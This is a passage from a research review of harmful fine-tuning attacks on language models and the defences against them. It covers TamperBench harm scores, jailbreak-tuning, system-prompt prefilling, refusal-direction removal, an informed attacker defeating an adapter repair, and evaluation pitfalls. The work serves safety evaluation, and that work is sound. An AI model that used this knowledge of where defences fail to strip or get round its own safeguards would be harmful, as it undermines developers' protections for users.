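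Averaged over the models, full fine-tuning reached a harm score of 0.82 and LoRA reached 0.81. The most effective version of jailbreak-tuning reached 0.84 and was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74.

TamperBench compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same models, data and scoring, with 40 attempts for each attack, and the difference is 0.01. The early demonstrations in 2023 couldn't show whether LoRA is the weaker attack. A provider therefore gains almost no protection by offering adapters instead of full fine-tuning, at least when the adapters cover every layer. TamperBench has no attack that leaves some layers frozen.

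The embedding attack had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It optimises a few vectors that accompany the request while the model runs and doesn't train the embedding matrix, so its result is weak evidence of what an attacker could do by training that matrix. Only one setting was tried, so the attack may also be stronger than this result suggests.

In a smaller test, the larger model was no safer. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83, with 30 attempts per model.

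### Why lost capability has to count

Without the limit on lost capability, the search can select an attack that ruins the model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the full fine-tuning attack that made Qwen3-8B most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, where guessing among ten options gives about 10%. Such a model readily complies with harmful requests but gives poor help with them.

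The limit on capability loss can also change which model or defence looks weakest. Suppose the most harmful attempt on model A scores 0.90 for harmfulness but halves the model's capability, while the best attempt that keeps A useful scores 0.70. On model B, one attempt scores 0.80 with almost no loss of capability. Without the limit, A looks easier to attack, but an attacker who wants a working model would do better with B. But some comparisons hold either way, as with safety-trained Qwen3 models, which generally ended up less harmful than their base versions with or without the limit.

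A low harm score can also come from a model's incompetence rather than its resistance to attack. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base had average harm scores of 0.76 and 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The small model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

One weakness of the limit is that it relies on 140 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that scores 45%, a tenth of the score is 4.5 points, or about six questions, and the sampling error is about 4 points. Using the same questions each time removes some of that noise, but an attempt close to the limit may still pass or fail by luck.

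The other weakness, which matters more for defences, is that the program compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack. A defence that has already damaged the model therefore lowers the standard the attacker has to meet. An attacker could instead start from the undefended model, if the developer has released it. Evaluations therefore need to report the defended model's capability before any attack alongside its harm score.

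### Defences under the same search

TAR is the clearest case of a defence that reduced harm but left the model much less capable. The worst-case harm score of the model its developers released was 0.12 lower than that of undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies. Accepting answers in other forms raised its score only to 24%, so answer format does not explain most of the loss.

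Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the original papers where they could. Some of the seven target particular layers or neurons and others the whole model:

| Defence | What it does before release | Result after the malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RSN-Tune | Trains selected safety neurons to refuse | Within 0.04 of no defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
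| T-Vaccine | Trains selected layers while disturbing their vectors | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell below 10% |
| Booster | Makes a simulated harmful step less effective | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
| CRL | Clusters the internal vectors for harmful requests | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
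| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell below 10% |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |

Neither the targeted nor the whole-model defences withstood the search. The results are less conclusive for individual methods, because a reimplementation can fail where the original worked. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from RSN-Tune against harmless fine-tuning, even when they ran the original code. The rewriting central to CTRL probably didn't cause its damage to the Llama models, because ordinary training on the same kinds of data without rewriting did similar damage.

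Some defences worked against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful. At 16 examples per step, that is at most 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. With tuned settings, Booster reduced the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A simplified version of TAR, which simulates one attack step instead of 64, reduced it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the harm score was still 0.82 or more for every version of both defences. Layer freezing also worked only with small numbers of harmful examples, so a claim about any of these methods needs to state how much harmful data the defence can withstand.

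A stronger search can also reverse a published conclusion. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Hossain and colleagues wrote that Triplet was often the most robust defence that also preserved capability. In the later version, which calls the method CRL, the released CRL model averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as with no defence. An earlier LoRA attack used 64 harmful examples and the later one uses 1,350, which may explain much of the change.

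### Following the whole attack

TamperBench records each attempt's result only after training ends. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is harder to attack than one that fails at step 50, but both may look the same at step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure safety and capability every 100 steps and multiply them:

score at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

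The index is the area under this curve over 500 steps of full fine-tuning, scaled to between 0 and 1. For two models that start at 0.5 and end at 0.2, the index is 0.47 if the model stays at 0.5 until step 400, but 0.23 if it drops to 0.2 by step 100 and stays there. Multiplying the safety and capability scores at each step also prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one step and capable at another.

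Safety here means the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, so the index measures whether hazardous knowledge comes back, not whether the model refuses. Capability is average accuracy on three general tests. These are some of the results for 11 models:

| Model | Index |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no added defence | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
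| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

(Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal vectors while teaching it to behave safely. Representation rerouting is another name for circuit breaking.)

Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that latent adversarial training gives the best balance among the defended Llama models. Its lead of 0.005 over a model with no added defence is weak evidence that the training helped. The two models come from different Llama releases, each test had only 100 questions, and halving the batch size changed the undefended model's index by 0.022.

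TAR's last place in the index shows that the model is hard to use, but not how much dangerous biology it still knows. Its average safety score was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Its capability score, 0.144, is also below what guessing should give, though TAR's developers had measured 54.7% on unrelated subjects. A model can score so far below chance only if it often fails to give a valid answer, which fits the missing answer letters in TamperBench.

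All the attacks used full fine-tuning at a single learning rate. In earlier tests, LoRA had largely broken TAR's biosecurity safeguard, so an index based only on full fine-tuning could make a defence like TAR look safer than it is.

### Attacks with an empty writable set

An attacker who runs a model on their own machine doesn't have to train it to attack it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two kinds of attack that change no weights. One combines a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removes the refusal direction from the model's internal vectors while the model runs.

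The study tried both attacks on Qwen3.5-9B, on SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and on a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model with a self-destructive safeguard like SEAM's. Harmful replies increased substantially, even though some of these safeguards were meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. The study recommends testing a model at the level of prompts, internal vectors and weights before release.

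A claim that a defence protects an open-weight model seems to need all three kinds of test, because a defence that survives a 40-attempt fine-tuning search hasn't made the model safe if a prefilled answer gets around it. A claim about a fine-tuning service may not need all three, because a provider that controls the prompt and runs the finished model can rule out some of these attacks.

### Testing an honest customer's model

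Searching for the most harmful result makes sense when a test models a deliberate attacker, but an honest customer chooses fine-tuning settings that make the model good at its task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that tests of accidental damage should choose settings the same way the customer does, because otherwise researchers can pick almost any settings and get almost any result.

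One study trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on harmless data, using four adapter configurations, and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes over the data. Harm usually rose in the first pass or two and fell later, while accuracy on the task kept improving. A study that stops after one pass could therefore report damage that a customer who trains to the end would largely avoid. This pattern isn't general, because Zhang and colleagues had found that the attack success rate on database queries kept rising up to 20 passes.

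Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto a safety subspace. The table gives task accuracy, then the share of replies that Llama-Guard labelled harmful:

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate version | Safe LoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
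| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% | 46.3%, 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 86.9%, 48.7% | 85.9%, 5.8% | 84.8%, 4.5% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the safest version of Safe LoRA over the most accurate one lowers accuracy by 18 points and harmful replies by less than a point. If a paper reported only safety, its readers would choose the wrong version. On Qwen3-8B, Safe LoRA made the model less accurate and more harmful.

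The 48.7% in the last row, apparently Safe LoRA's best result, is suspect. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered even harmful requests with a single letter. In a sample of such replies from a Qwen3-4B model, Llama-Guard labelled many as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone cause harm. Safe LoRA made the replies more coherent, so some of its apparent safety benefit probably came from restoring normal sentences.

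Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, with every safety score. They tested only harmless training data, and a deliberate attacker has no reason to choose the version of the model that does best on maths.

### Five checks for a defence

A search over settings can also miss attacks that depend on knowing how the defence works. For example, the attacker who defeated the top-two repair of an adapter added a term to the loss that spread the update over more directions. No choice of learning rate or rank in TamperBench would have produced that attack.

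Lee and colleagues propose five checks based on the failures they found, which the table gives with one result for each:

| Check | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informed attacker | Repeats the attack with knowledge of the defence | Refusal fell to 0% under both layer freezing and top-two repair |
| Reported range | Says at which dose the defence works and at which it fails | Freezing held on Llama-3.1-8B with 5 harmful examples and failed by 100 |
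| Harmless requests | Counts how many of these the defended model refuses | One repair that restored 98% refusal also refused 66% of harmless requests |
| Matched control | Makes an equally large change without the defence's special ingredient | Simple shrinking restored 94% to 98% refusal after the spread-out attack, as projection did |
| Something to observe | Gives the defender a sign that the defence has failed | A detector caught 3 of 14 failed repairs |

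The matched control is perhaps the check that published defences most often lack. Meng and colleagues, for instance, ran their fine-tuning tests of SEAL without one, so the tests can't show whether putting the extra safety training into the shared experts matters.

A sign of failure is useful only if it rarely appears on honest jobs. Lee and colleagues' detector flagged 3 of 75 harmless adapters. A provider could lower the detector's threshold to catch more failed repairs, but would have to reject many honest customers, because the failures it missed scored well inside the harmless range.

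The five checks don't include a search over attack settings like TamperBench's, which could change the results of Lee and colleagues' own freezing tests. They repeated each attack with three random seeds but kept the learning rate and most other settings the same. OLMo-2-13B still refused at least 90% of harmful requests when the attacker could train only its last layer, but it might refuse fewer after 40 attempts with different settings. Until someone runs that search, the result is better treated as a reason for further testing than as a defence.

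### How the scorer changes a result

Refusal matching and Llama-Guard gave conflicting results for 9,653 of the 91,090 replies that Lee and colleagues scored. If a researcher used only Llama-Guard and counted every reply it labelled safe as a refusal, that would add 8,917 replies to the refusals and remove 736, raising the overall refusal rate by 9 percentage points.

The error is much larger for some defences than for others. When Lee and colleagues froze OLMo-2-13B up to its transition depth and attacked it with 100 harmful examples, refusal matching gave a refusal rate of 0% to 1%. Llama-Guard labelled 23% to 63% of the replies unsafe, so subtracting that share from 100% would give an apparent refusal rate of 37% to 77%. One researcher could report that the freeze failed completely, and another that it preserved more than half of the model's refusals.

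Neither scorer is better in every case. Refusal matching can count a reply that endlessly repeats an apology as a refusal. Of 28,417 replies that passed as coherent refusals, 1,273 were degenerate text, nearly all of them from one control experiment. Llama-Guard is less reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on, such as the single letters from the multiple-choice models. Reporting refusal, harm and coherence separately lets readers see which of these problems a study has.

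Two scorers designed to measure harm can give different results. Hossain and colleagues rescored their results with a small model trained to imitate the StrongREJECT rubric. After malicious attacks, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 on this scorer, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. That 0.35 reduction looks far better than the 0.12 reduction in worst-case harm under the first scorer. Part of the gap arises because one figure is an average and the other a worst case, but a developer could still make TAR look more effective by reporting only the second scorer's result.

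The choice of test requests can also change the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems and judged its replies with Llama-Guard. The trained model was clearly less harmful than the original on the requests from SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on a set of 500 requests chosen for plainly harmful intent.

### A statement of scope for layer freezing

SPPFT, the method of Li and colleagues that freezes a band of middle layers, is a good example for a worked statement because two groups have tested it. The figures from tests with harmful data alone come from Lee and colleagues, and the others from Li and colleagues:

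| Item | SPPFT |
|---|---|
| Who can apply it | A provider that runs the training, or an honest user of open weights |
| Frozen | Layers 6–14 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6–12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–11 of gemma-2b-it or 11–15 of Phi-3-mini |
| Writable | Every other parameter, except that Lee and colleagues also froze the embedding and output matrices |
| Where it worked | With 1,000 to 4,000 examples and no harmful requests, the share of harmful requests answered rose by less than 5 points on average |
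| Where it partly worked | With 50 malicious examples among 1,000 ordinary ones, two models answered about 8% of harmful requests |
| Where it failed | With 200 malicious examples among 1,000 ordinary ones, those two models answered 68% and 79%; with 100 harmful examples alone, all four refused 19% or less |
| Matched control | With 100 harmful examples alone, freezing an equally wide band higher up did about as well |

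These tests have several gaps. Lee and colleagues took all their harmful examples from one collection and never used more than 100. They ran their LoRA attacks on other models with other layers frozen, so the results don't show how well freezing the published bands works when customers train adapters, as they do on Microsoft's service. Both groups used only supervised fine-tuning, although some services also offer preference optimization. Nobody has tested SPPFT with a search like TamperBench's.

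A provider could fairly say that freezing these layers greatly reduces accidental loss of refusal on four small models and gives some protection when a few dozen malicious examples are mixed into a much larger ordinary dataset. It could not fairly say that SPPFT withstands fine-tuning attacks. The provider should also report how many harmful examples its data filter lets through, because Li and colleagues rely on such a filter to keep out openly malicious data.
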